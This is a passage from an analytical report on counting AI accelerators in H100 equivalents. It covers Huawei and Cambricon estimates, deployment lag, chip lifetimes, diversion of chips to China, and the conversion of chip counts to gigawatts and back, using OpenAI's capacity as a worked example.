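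The mistake added about 0.7 million H100e to a world total that Epoch AI then put at more than 15 million, an error of roughly 5%. It was far more serious for estimates of Amazon's or Anthropic's compute. It is also weak evidence about the accuracy of the TPU count, which starts from a supplier's reported revenue rather than from buildings.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Huawei's Ascend chips are China's leading accelerators. There is no revenue model for them, so Epoch AI combines estimates by outside analysts. Most of these estimates have appeared only in press reports, without the calculations behind them.

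| Source | Year | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 2024 | 450,000 | 50,000 |
| Bernstein | 2024 | 450,000 | no estimate |
| *Financial Times* | 2024 | 200,000 | no estimate |
| SemiAnalysis | 2025 | 152,000 | 653,000 |
| Bernstein | 2025 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Bloomberg | 2025 | no estimate | about 300,000 |

For 2025, SemiAnalysis counts 15% more chips than Bernstein but about 40% more computing power (about 0.55 million H100e compared with 0.39 million). The gap in computing power is wider because 910Cs, which are more than twice as fast as 910Bs, make up a larger share of SemiAnalysis's count. Epoch AI mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is far more detailed, and assumes 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs.

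The US Commerce Department gave a much lower figure for 2025, 200,000 Ascend chips of all kinds. It may have counted only chips made entirely in China, whereas Huawei had also used processor silicon from TSMC and imported memory. Epoch AI's quarterly data can't show when Huawei's growth occurred within a year, because Epoch AI divides each year's total equally among the four quarters.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange and publishes the number of chips it makes and sells. Its 2025 annual report gives 117,436 units sold. The growth rates in the report imply that it sold about 38,900 units in 2024 but produced only about 25,000.

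The totals cover all of Cambricon's products, from data-centre accelerators to small chips for other devices. Epoch AI separates them as follows.

1. Outside estimates put 2024 sales of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main accelerator, at 25,000 to 26,000, which matches the production figure. That leaves about 13,900 small chips.
2. Small chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each. A Siyuan 590 sold for about 46,560 yuan.
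3. In 2025 revenue from small chips fell to 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, this makes about 7,200 chips.
4. Subtracting them from the year's total leaves about 110,200 Siyuan 590s.

Counting every unit Cambricon sold in 2024 as an accelerator would overstate the number of accelerators by 56%, although the small chips brought in only about 0.5% of revenue. In 2025 the same mistake would add less than 7%. Purchases by ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, support the 2024 figure. ByteDance reportedly bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, 80% of the total, and Cambricon's largest customer, widely believed to be ByteDance, provided 79.1% of Cambricon's revenue.

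The speed of Cambricon's Siyuan 590 is less certain than the number sold. One report gives 512 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which makes it equivalent to 0.26 H100e. Another gives 345 trillion at 16 bits, which is 0.35 of an H100's speed at that precision. Cambricon's 2025 sales come to about 29,000 or 38,000 H100e, depending on which speed is used, and both totals are tiny compared with Google's.

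### One unit for different designs

The table puts Epoch AI's estimates side by side, with Amazon's own figure as the basis for Trainium2.

| Chips | 2024, millions | 2024, million H100e | 2025, millions | 2025, million H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPUs | 2.19 | 0.73 | 2.35 (to 2 November) | 2.17 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Huawei Ascend | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
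| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Google bought slightly more TPUs in the first ten months of 2025 than in the whole of 2024, but their rated computing power was three times as high. Converting to H100e captures that improvement but is less reliable for comparing different designs.

The H100's 8-bit rating is for decimal numbers, while the ratings Epoch AI uses for the 910B and the Siyuan 590 are for whole numbers. Huawei has published no 8-bit rating for the 910C, so Epoch AI doubles its 16-bit speed of about 800 trillion operations per second. If the 910C's 8-bit mode also handles only whole numbers, a developer who trains with 8-bit decimals on H100s would have to use 16 bits on the 910C. For that job, the 910C would be worth 0.40 H100e instead of 0.77.

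Counting chips in H100e leaves out memory, which Google evidently valued. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid about $6,000 for a TPU v5p and $4,100 for a v6e, although the v6e has twice the rated speed. Measured in H100e, each dollar spent on v5ps therefore bought only a third as much computing as a dollar spent on v6es. Google probably still kept buying v5ps for months after the v6e arrived. The v5p has much more memory, which makes it better suited to some training work.

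**Networking.** Large training runs divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* describes how Google and Amazon link their chips into clusters that work as one computer. Two clusters with the same H100e rating can train the same model at quite different speeds if their links differ.

Public specifications have improved a great deal since de Vries-Gao found none he could use. By February 2026, the database by You and colleagues listed 8-bit speeds for all 27 chip types it covered and memory sizes for 26. Power ratings were missing only for Amazon's older chips. Some entries are still estimates, particularly for Chinese chips. For TPUs, the larger gaps are now in prices and in how many chips of each generation Google buys.

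### Custom chips in 2026

*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Those TPUs equal 2 million H100e, so an error of ten percentage points in Broadcom's margin would change the quarter's count by about half a million H100e. This one-quarter error would be more than half the size of the Trainium2 error.

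Forecasts for all of 2026 vary more than twofold. An industry expert interviewed by the research firm Third Bridge expected Google to deploy 2 to 3 million TPUs. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, forecast 3.3 million. According to Parameter, GF Securities forecast 4.5 million, including 4.1 million through Broadcom. The Broadcom figure now looks too high. If Broadcom shipped as many TPUs in the first quarter as in the second, and shipments grow by another 65% in the fourth, its total for the year would be about 3.1 million.

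Broadcom's revenue also no longer covers every TPU. Broadcom has acknowledged that it will not win all of Google's orders, according to DIGITIMES's *Google TPU orders shift as MediaTek, Marvell, and Broadcom split market*. Google wants to avoid Broadcom's 15 to 20% markup by working with the Taiwanese company MediaTek, according to Counterpoint Research's *MediaTek to Contribute 1 in 4 AI ASIC Server Compute Shipments* (2026). That markup is probably only part of what Broadcom earns. If it were the whole profit, the $12 billion in the example above would have bought about 6 million v6e chips, and TSMC did not have enough packaging capacity in early 2025 to make nearly that many.

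Google has begun to sell TPUs as well as use them. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports that Google sells complete TPU systems to customers, including Anthropic, for their own data centres. The same chip can then appear in both Broadcom's revenue and Google's, so an analyst who adds the two will count it twice.

Other companies' designs are still a small part of the total. DIGITIMES forecast 1.47 million chips for Amazon in 2026, 600,000 for Meta and 330,000 for Microsoft. Meta said in March that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, but most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Epoch AI leaves out chips from Meta, Microsoft, Intel and several start-ups, which it thinks together probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. That could still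 have been as much as 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, almost three times the Trainium2 error.

Counterpoint Research forecasts that shipments of custom-designed chips will pass 15 million a year in 2028 and overtake those of data-centre GPUs. If that is right, most new accelerators will be of the kind that outsiders find hardest to count.

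## From chips sold to chips in operation

Sales figures count the chips that manufacturers have delivered, including some that owners have not yet installed and others that they have already scrapped. Bitcoin analysts avoid most of this problem because a machine that is off adds nothing to the hash rate. They only have to work out which models are running, and the profitability threshold helps them do it.

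### The missing profitability test

At any moment, a trillion guesses earn the same expected income for every Bitcoin miner, so outsiders can use one public figure to tell which machines are worth running. There is no equivalent figure for income per FLOP. Meta, for example, uses its accelerators both to develop AI models and to choose the posts and advertisements its users see, and outsiders can't tell how much either use earns per FLOP.

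Rental prices are the nearest substitute for mining revenue. An H100 on a three-year contract rented for about $1.30 an hour in August 2025, according to a SemiAnalysis survey that Epoch AI uses. The chip and its share of the server and network draw up to 1,453 watts. At the $0.05 per kilowatt-hour that the Cambridge researchers assume for miners, that electricity costs up to 7.3 cents an hour, or about 6% of the rent. Electricity would have to cost about $0.89 per kilowatt-hour to equal the rent.

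Even the A100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2020, would pass the test. If it earned as much per H100e as an H100, it would bring in 41 cents an hour and use less than 5 cents' worth of electricity. A profitability threshold like the one used for Bitcoin mining would therefore exclude almost none of the accelerators in Epoch AI's sales data.

Rents also vary too much to give a single threshold. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. In the survey a year earlier, the GB300, then Nvidia's best chip, rented for $3.96 an hour.

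A shortage of power is a better reason than electricity costs to retire a working accelerator. One megawatt of IT power can run about 1,080 A100s (340 H100e) or about 480 Blackwell GB200s (1,210 H100e). An owner who can't get more power therefore has reason to replace A100s that still earn far more than their electricity costs, because GB200s would provide 3.6 times as much computing. Bitcoin miners had a similar reason to replace old machines in 2021, when they ran short of space. Outsiders can't calculate when a power shortage will lead an owner to retire AI chips, because that depends on how much spare power the owner has and how many new chips it can buy.

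### Deployment lag

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom record a sale when they deliver the hardware, and the buyer is often a company that builds servers. The chips then have to be installed in servers, shipped to a data centre and put into operation. Epoch AI has found little detailed evidence on how long this takes. It assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters, with a middle value of about one quarter.

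The main reference for how long chips take to enter operation is CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs. In May 2025 CoreWeave said its hardware took about three months to go from delivery to earning money, and by late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks". Neither figure includes time that chips spend at a server builder before CoreWeave receives them.

If the lag is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 are those sold by the end of September. That is how Epoch AI gets from 20 million H100e sold to 16 million in operation. When the stock grows steadily, the calculation is:

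share in operation = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor ^ lag in years)

At the growth rate of 3.3-fold a year that Epoch AI published in January 2026, a three-month lag between sale and operation means that 1 ÷ 3.3^0.25, or 74%, of the computing power sold is in operation. Each further three months of lag cuts the remaining share by 26%. At the newer rate of 2.5-fold a year, each three months cuts it by about a fifth.

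| Lag | Share running at 3.3-fold growth | Share running at 2.5-fold growth | Epoch AI's figures for end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a quarter | 86% | 89% | no estimate |
| One quarter | 74% | 80% | 80% |
| Two quarters | 55% | 63% | 60% |

The same lag therefore leaves a larger share of chips not yet running at a company that is growing faster. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Google's own stock of chips grew 3.7-fold in 2025 and 69% of it was running at the end of the year, while Meta's grew 2.8-fold and 74% of it was running.

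The lag between a chip's sale and its operation has little effect on estimates of growth as long as it stays constant. In an earlier analysis of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI tried lags of one month and six months instead of its usual three. The estimated stock in early 2025 ranged from 3×10^21 to 5×10^21 FLOP/s, but the growth rate stayed close to 2.3-fold a year.

Applying one typical lag to every chip can give the wrong number in operation, even when the typical lag is right. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start almost at once. If 20 million H100e have been sold and that total triples every year, a uniform lag of one year puts 6.7 million in operation, but the true figure is 11.1 million. Using the average wait of eight months gives 9.6 million. Both estimates are too low because many of the chips were sold recently, and a uniform lag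 leaves out the recent ones that started immediately.

Amazon's total for Trainium2 and the analysts' estimates for Huawei may refer to installed chips rather than delivered ones. If so, they already include the lag between delivery and installation, and subtracting another quarter would count it twice.

Bitcoin machines also take time to reach their sites. Neumueller found estimates of delivery times from one week to a month or more, so the Cambridge index assumes a two-month delay. This delay affects only the assumed mix of machine models, because the hash rate already excludes machines in transit. Bitcoin's growth has also been slower. The hash rate rose by 65% in the year of Neumueller's import test, so each quarter of lag would have taken only about 12% off a count based on sales.

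### Delivered chips that cannot start

The best-documented recent delay came early in 2025, when many racks of GB200s reportedly overheated and cloud companies that had already received them had to wait months to use them. Epoch AI concludes that an unusually small share of the computing power sold was running in the first half of that year. It knows of no comparable problem with the GB300.

There is much less evidence on chips that are waiting for electricity or buildings. Epoch AI mentions power delays as a possible cause of idle chips but has no count of the chips affected. It argues that a severe, lasting bottleneck would eventually reduce sales, because companies would stop buying chips they couldn't install. By this reasoning, strong sales suggest that most chips bought earlier have been installed. The inference is reasonable over a few years but weak for the latest few quarters, since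 a company may buy chips early to secure its supply.

Rental prices don't show how many chips are in operation either. Prices per GPU-hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, which Epoch AI links to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. But prices would also rise if many chips were stuck in warehouses, because customers can only rent the ones that run.

Idle chips would have to be very common to change the world total much. If 25% of all chips took six months to start running and the rest took three, about 15 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025 instead of 16 million.

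The effect on a single company can be much larger, because data centres bring chips online in large blocks. SpaceX's Colossus 2 site had 110,000 GPUs running by October 2025 and another 110,000 by April 2026. Epoch AI gives a one-in-three chance that at least some of the second block was running at the end of December. The whole block would have increased the 554,000 H100e that SpaceX's two Colossus sites already had by 50%.

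Counting chips at individual sites avoids the lag if the observer can tell when each building starts operating. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. That percentage depends on an estimate of the world total, so the site count can't yet confirm it.

### Retirement

The time a company takes to write off its accelerators is one indication of how long they last. Epoch AI estimates the yearly cost of SpaceX's Colossus 1 by assuming that the company writes off the $6 billion spent on it over six years. But a write-off period doesn't show when the owner unplugs the chips. Nvidia started shipping the H100 in late 2022, so no H100 has yet been in use for six years.

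Recorded GPU failure rates vary widely. Ostrouchov and colleagues (2017) followed 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs for six years and found that each failed once every 2.9 years on average. Grattafiori and colleagues (2024) reported 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days among the 16,384 H100s training Meta's Llama 3.1 model, or about one per GPU every nine years. Not every failure destroys the chip, so chips may last longer than these intervals. In its earlier analysis, Epoch AI assumed an average chip life of five years, roughly the geometric mean of three and nine. Its chip sales documentation now gives a likely range of three to six years, but its totals don't subtract any retired chips.

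Academic estimates of a Bitcoin machine's lifetime are about a year and a half or less, while industry estimates are three to five years. This disagreement doesn't affect the hash rate, but a count of AI chips in operation requires assuming a lifetime.

Older accelerators can stay in use after they stop being the best choice for large training runs, because they can still run finished models for users. The rental market suggests they remain valuable. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, where about 200,000 of the 230,000 GPUs are Hoppers.

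For now, the stock of AI chips is growing so fast that errors about how many old chips have been retired have little effect on estimates of total computing power. Nvidia's Volta generation, introduced in 2017, supplied 96% of the computing power of the company's AI chips at the start of 2020 and 2% at the end of 2024. In Epoch AI's model, about a quarter of Volta's capacity had failed by the end of 2024, so nearly all of the fall in its share came from the addition of newer chips.

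If every chip runs for exactly L years and the total number of chips ever sold grows by a factor of g each year, the share of those chips that have been retired is 1 ÷ g^L.

| Lifetime | Retired at 3.3-fold growth | Retired at 2.5-fold growth | Retired at 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.8% | 6.4% | 30% |
| 4 years | 0.8% | 2.6% | 20% |
| 5 years | 0.3% | 1.0% | 13% |
| 6 years | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9% |

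These are shares of computing power. Retired chips would account for a larger share of electricity use, because an A100 draws about 3.6 times as much power per H100e as a GB200.

### An estimate for the end of 2026

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the industry will have sold about 53 million H100e by the end of 2026. With a lag of one quarter between sale and operation, about 42 million of them would be running. The figure would be 47 million with a lag of half a quarter and 33 million with a lag of two quarters. The difference between one and two quarters is 9 million H100e, more than the world total at the end of 2024.

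Chip retirement changes the estimate far less. In the sales data that Epoch AI published in January 2026, chips sold in 2022 and 2023 total about 1.6 million H100e. If all of them had stopped running by the end of 2026, the central estimate would fall from 42 million to about 40 million. If only the 2022 chips had stopped, it would fall by 0.3 million.

This would change if sales stopped growing. If they stayed at 11 million H100e a quarter, roughly the level projected for late 2026, total sales would reach about 230 million by the end of 2030. A one-quarter lag would remove only 5% of these, but a three-year lifetime would remove about 42% and a six-year lifetime about 3%. Forecasts for the 2030s therefore need much better evidence on lifetimes than today's estimates do.

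### Owners and places

Rental and resale change who uses a chip, and sometimes where it is, but not how many chips exist. They can still cause double counting. Until April 2026, Epoch AI's ownership estimates counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under Oracle and under "Other". According to its change log, this added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the total.

Second-hand chips create a similar risk in counts of data centres, because one chip can be counted at both its old and new sites. Epoch AI reasons that if chips stay at their first site for three years and the stock grows 2.3-fold a year, second-hand chips can make up at most about a twelfth of the total. A count of manufacturers' sales avoids this problem because it includes each chip only once.

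Some Nvidia chips reach China despite US export controls. They are already counted in Nvidia's sales, so they raise estimates of China's computing power but not of the world total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that they amounted to 660,000 H100e through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would have come from diverted chips.

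The researchers estimated the quantity in two ways and then blended the results.

1. They added up the cases in indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100e. They reduced this for allegations that might be false and for chips that might never have reached China. They then scaled it up for undetected cases, with a central guess that 25% of the volume had come to light. The result was 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
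2. They multiplied the estimated number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold in a year, and added an allowance for chips that buyers had obtained without a middleman. This gave 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The detection rate is the weakest input, because nobody can observe the cases that went undetected. Epoch AI drew partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud and used a range of 10% to 80%. Two alleged cases also make up almost 90% of the 282,000 H100e, so a court ruling on either could change the estimate considerably.

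The blended range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is narrower than either of the two ranges it combines. Averaging justifies a narrower range only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. These estimates share some cases and news reports, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000, and its count of sellers follows the CNAS model closely. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and got 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because it assumes that about half of the chips diverted in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth around 2.5 H100e.

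Customs data provide a separate, partial check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per H100e in the largest alleged case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e. Records of the same trade can disagree for reasons other than diversion, and these cover only trade through Malaysia, so they support the view that diversion is large but don't narrow the range much.

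These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which US rules generally allow. Even a correct estimate of the chips inside China can therefore understate the computing power that Chinese developers use.

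## Converting between chips and electricity

Analysts can use manufacturers' power ratings to convert an estimated number of operating chips into electricity use, but they also have to estimate how far below those ratings the chips run. They can reverse the calculation to convert a company's stated gigawatts into a number of chips.

### From chips to gigawatts

The forward calculation is:

average site power = chips × TDP × server overhead × power utilisation × PUE

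Server overhead is the rated power of a complete server divided by the combined TDP of its accelerators. It covers the ordinary processors, memory, fans and network cards.

De Vries-Gao applied this formula to the chips he had counted from TSMC's packaging capacity for 2023 and 2024. The Nvidia and AMD chips have a combined TDP of 3.8 GW, and 4.14 million Hoppers at 700 watts each make up 2.9 GW of that.

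| Step | Nvidia and AMD | All makers |
|---|---|---|
| Combined TDP of the chips | 3.8 GW | 6.7 GW |
| × 1.79 for the rest of the server | 6.8 GW | 12.0 GW |
| × 0.65 for power utilisation | 4.4 GW | 7.8 GW |
| × 1.2 for PUE | 5.3 GW | 9.4 GW |
| × 8,760 hours | 46 TWh a year | 82 TWh a year |

The 5.3 GW result covers only Nvidia and AMD, while the 9.4 GW result adds his scaled-up allowance for all other makers, so the two are not the ends of an error range. If those makers add 1.3 to 1.8 GW of TDP instead of 2.9 GW, as later estimates suggest, the higher result falls to between 7.1 and 7.8 GW.

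Neither column includes chips made in 2025, so the annual totals should be lower than AI's real consumption in that year.

The other inputs affect the estimate about as much as the chip count does. De Vries-Gao varied utilisation from 55% to 75% and PUE from 1.1 to 1.3. The estimated power demand of the Nvidia and AMD systems ranges from 4.1 GW with both inputs at their lowest to 6.6 GW with both at their highest.

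### What an H100 server draws

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts (kW). *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) examines how much power such servers actually draw, using measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States and benchmark data from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a company that rents out GPUs. The table lists most of the paper's training jobs. ResNet is a small image classifier, and the others are language models.

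| Training job | Servers | Average, kW | Peak, kW | Average as share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 13 billion parameters | 1 | 7.79 | 8.42 | 76% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 8 | 7.73 | 8.73 | 76% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 64 | 7.67 | 8.45 | 75% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 1 | 6.78 | 7.32 | 66% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 64 | 5.91 | 8.76 | 58% |
| ResNet, large batches | 1 | 5.76 | 6.48 | 56% |
| ResNet, small batches | 1 | 4.60 | 5.02 | 45% |

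No server reached its rated power. Even a stress test that ran the GPUs and CPUs at full load drew 8.4 kW, or 82% of the rating. An idle server drew 1.8 kW.

The 64-server Llama job lasted less than two minutes, so startup and shutdown probably pulled its average down. The longer language-model jobs are a better guide to large training runs. Most averaged about 75%, so 65% looks somewhat low for a busy training cluster. A server that is idle for 10% of its hours and draws 7.79 kW for the rest would average 7.19 kW, or 70% of its rating. Raising de Vries-Gao's utilisation from 65% to 76% would increase the 5.3 GW figure to 6.2 GW.

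These measurements may not represent the whole AI fleet. All the jobs were training runs on H100s, and the largest used 512 GPUs, while the largest commercial runs use tens of thousands. Much of the industry's computing is inference, and a server waiting for users' requests may draw much less power than one that is training a model.

Many published estimates multiply GPU-hours by the chip's TDP, which leaves out the rest of the server. Eight H100s have a combined TDP of 5.6 kW, 28% below what the 13-billion-parameter Llama job used. Using the full server rating instead gives a figure 31% too high. Across all their jobs, Newkirk and colleagues found average errors of 27% for the chip rating and 37% for the server rating. They then fitted a model that predicts power from the number of operations each server performs per training step, and its average error was about 11%.

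The server overhead also depends on what an analyst includes. For an H100, Epoch AI starts from the server rating of 1,275 watts per GPU and adds 14% for other IT equipment, such as network switches. The total is 1,453 watts, or 2.08 times the chip's TDP, compared with 1.79 times in de Vries-Gao's calculation. At Epoch AI's ratio, the Nvidia and AMD systems would draw 6.2 GW even at 65% utilisation.

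### Cooling and other building loads

The average data centre worldwide has a PUE of 1.56, according to de Vries-Gao. He assumed 1.2 after citing new efficiency rules, such as Germany's, that require lower values. Alphabet reported 1.1 for its sites in 2023. With a PUE of 1.56 instead of 1.2, the 5.3 GW would become 6.9 GW.

Server fans make PUE hard to compare between sites. An air-cooled H100 server contains 12 fan modules, and their electricity counts as IT power because it passes through the server's meter. If the owner changes to liquid cooling, pumps outside the server do some of the cooling. IT power then falls and PUE can rise, even if the site uses less electricity in total. An analyst who multiplies the rated power of an air-cooled server by the PUE of a liquid-cooled building counts part of the cooling twice.

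An example from Newkirk and colleagues may have a similar problem. They estimate that training a model for 90 days on 20,000 H100s uses 49 gigawatt-hours (GWh) across the whole site, assuming each eight-GPU server draws 7.3 kW. Using the server's rated power instead gives 68 GWh. Both figures include a PUE of 1.1 and a further 10% for losses in power conversion and switching, but the paper's definition of PUE already covers losses in power distribution. Without the extra 10%, the 49 GWh estimate would fall to about 43 GWh.

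### The world total

All data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Total use rose by about 70 TWh, and if AI-focused sites accounted for all of that, their use rose from 140 to 210 TWh, which is an upper limit. The true figure is lower if other data centres' use also grew.

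Epoch AI's chip counts allow a separate estimate for 2025.

1. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of the year, as Epoch AI estimates with a deployment lag of one quarter. If the operating stock tripled during the year, as the number sold did, it started at about 5.3 million.
2. OpenAI's chips provided about 640 H100e per megawatt at the end of 2024 and 916 a year later, for reasons explained below. If the world's chips were similar, their rated IT power rose from 8.3 to 17.5 GW.
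3. With steady growth, the average over the year was 12.3 GW.
4. Multiplying by 0.65 for utilisation and 1.2 for PUE gives 9.6 GW, or 84 TWh. With 76% utilisation it would be 99 TWh.

That is 17 to 20% of the electricity used by all data centres. It is well below the ceiling of 210 TWh and slightly above de Vries-Gao's 82 TWh for the older chips alone.

The growth rates agree less well. In this calculation, AI's power capacity rises 2.1-fold in a year, while the IEA reports a 50% rise in electricity use for AI-focused data centres. The agency's satellite tracking gives a closer match, with capacity at the most advanced AI sites more than tripling in 18 months, or about 2.1-fold a year. The 50% figure may include older sites that grew little. New buildings also take time to fill with working servers, so electricity use can lag behind capacity.

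The IEA's projections are only a partial check on chip counts, because they depend on similar data. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* reports that expected shipments of AI servers were a "key input" to the agency's 2025 projection that all data centres would use 945 TWh in 2030. The agency has changed that total little since. It projected 950 TWh earlier in 2026 and, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), roughly 1,000 TWh in its November outlook.

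The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that the chips sold by late 2025 required over 10 GW. This figure also needs a label, because it probably covers the chips without the rest of the servers. At 916 H100e per megawatt, 15 million H100e would have a rated IT power of about 16 GW.

### Two forecasts

In 2023 de Vries-Gao, who then published as Alex de Vries, forecast that AI servers could use 85 to 134 TWh a year by 2027. He assumed Nvidia would sell 1.5 million servers that year and that each would run at its full rated power around the clock. They would use 85 TWh if each drew 6.5 kW, the rating of an A100 server, and 134 TWh if each drew 10.2 kW, the rating of an H100 server. He left out cooling and all servers sold in earlier years.

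AI reached that range about two years early. By the estimate above, it used 84 to 99 TWh in 2025 and was using electricity at a rate of about 119 TWh a year by the end of that year. In mid-2026 Ostrovsky put AI's power draw at tens of gigawatts, and a steady 20 GW uses 175 TWh a year.

His next forecast was too high. In 2025 de Vries-Gao projected that AI systems could draw 23 GW by the end of that year, if TSMC doubled its packaging capacity and the power of newly made chips doubled with it. On the assumptions used above, the 20 million H100e sold by then would draw about 17 GW, even if all of them had been running. Most of the difference comes from his estimate for custom chips. Correcting that alone would lower the projection to 17–19 GW. He had also warned that low yields or weaker demand for packaging could slow the growth, and TSMC's customers did leave some of its capacity unused late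 in the year.

### From gigawatts to chips

To go backward, an analyst divides by everything the forward formula multiplies by:

H100e = average site power ÷ PUE ÷ power utilisation × H100e per megawatt of rated IT power

A conversion that starts from rated IT power needs only the last factor, which varies a lot between chips. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates of each chip's rated IT power, including its share of the server and network.

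| Chip | Watts per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 754 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 1,210 |

A gigawatt of IT power could therefore correspond to 690,000 or 1.21 million H100e. Google's TPU fleet falls between these, at about 1.009 million H100e per gigawatt.

The watts per chip are also uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for the extra IT equipment runs from 0% to 35% of the servers' rated power, which gives 580 to 780 H100e per megawatt for a site full of H100s. Amazon has published no power rating for the Trainium2, so the 871-watt figure comes from Epoch AI's modelling of data centres.

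It is easy to leave out utilisation when converting electricity to chips, which makes the chip count too low. Suppose a utility's meter shows that a site draws 100 megawatts on average, with a PUE of 1.2 and a power utilisation of 70%. The site's rated IT power is 100 ÷ 1.2 ÷ 0.7, or 119 megawatts, enough for 82,000 H100s. Dividing only by PUE would give 83 megawatts and 57,000 H100s.

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

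The backward calculation works best for OpenAI, because the company has disclosed a series of capacity figures and mostly uses Nvidia chips. Epoch AI converts the figure for the end of 2025 as follows.

1. OpenAI's figure is 1,900 megawatts. The company seems to round to the nearest 100, so the true value could be up to 50 megawatts higher or lower.
2. The figure may be slightly wrong even apart from rounding. Epoch AI allows for an error of 10% downward to 20% upward.
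3. There is a 10% chance that the figure covers whole buildings. In those cases the model divides it by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7. The median IT power after these adjustments is 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% range of 1,441 to 2,291.
4. OpenAI rents most chips on contracts of several years, so its old chips stay in use while it adds new ones. The model assumes that each year's additions have the same mix as Nvidia's sales, shifted by a deployment lag of half a quarter to two quarters.
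5. Dividing the power among the chip types, and converting each to H100e, gives 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

Excluding A100s, the mix at the end of 2025 was about three Hoppers to every two Blackwells. A fleet with that mix has about 945 H100e per megawatt, so 1,950 megawatts would power 1.84 million H100e. OpenAI's older A100s probably explain most of the difference between that figure and 1.74 million.

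OpenAI would have had 1.31 million H100e if all 1,900 megawatts had powered H100s, and 2.30 million if all of it had powered GB200s. Epoch AI's interval is almost as wide as the range between these extremes, although its model rules both out. Knowing the approximate mix of chips removes one source of error, but the power figure, the lag and the extra IT equipment are still uncertain.

The lag matters because Blackwells began shipping only around the end of 2024. A longer lag means OpenAI had received fewer of them by December 2025 and more of its new power went to Hoppers. Varying the lag across the range Epoch AI considers multiplies the result by 0.83 to 1.16.

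Newer chips also do more computing per megawatt, so growth in power understates growth in computing. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's capacity at 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. Dividing capacity by disclosed power gives roughly 515, 640 and 916 H100e per megawatt at the ends of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Over those two years, OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold and its computing capacity about 17-fold.

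Spending provides a check on estimates of a company's computing capacity. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on renting computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimated the company's annual rate of spending at the end of each year from these totals, then divided by rental prices. If spending grew steadily, the rate at the end of 2025 was about $24.5 billion a year. At $1.70 per H100e-hour, that pays for about 1.64 million H100e running all year, which is the median of Epoch AI's spending model.

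The two estimates differ by only 6% and share few inputs, but such close agreement is partly luck, because the spending model's 90% interval runs from 1.14 to 2.41 million. For the end of 2024, the same methods gave 506,000 and 384,000 H100e, a 32% gap. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because it needs fewer assumptions about how spending changed within the year.

**IT power or total power.** Epoch AI reads the 1.9 GW as IT power for two reasons. Technology companies usually quote power that way, and if the figure covered whole buildings, the total would be surprisingly low, at just over 1 million H100e. The second reason depends on a high PUE. Dividing 1.74 million by a PUE of 1.7 gives 1.02 million, but dividing by the 1.2 that de Vries-Gao used gives 1.45 million, which is well within the range from OpenAI's spending. Neither the spending nor the size of the result therefore rules out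 total power, and the case for IT power rests mostly on how companies usually quote it.
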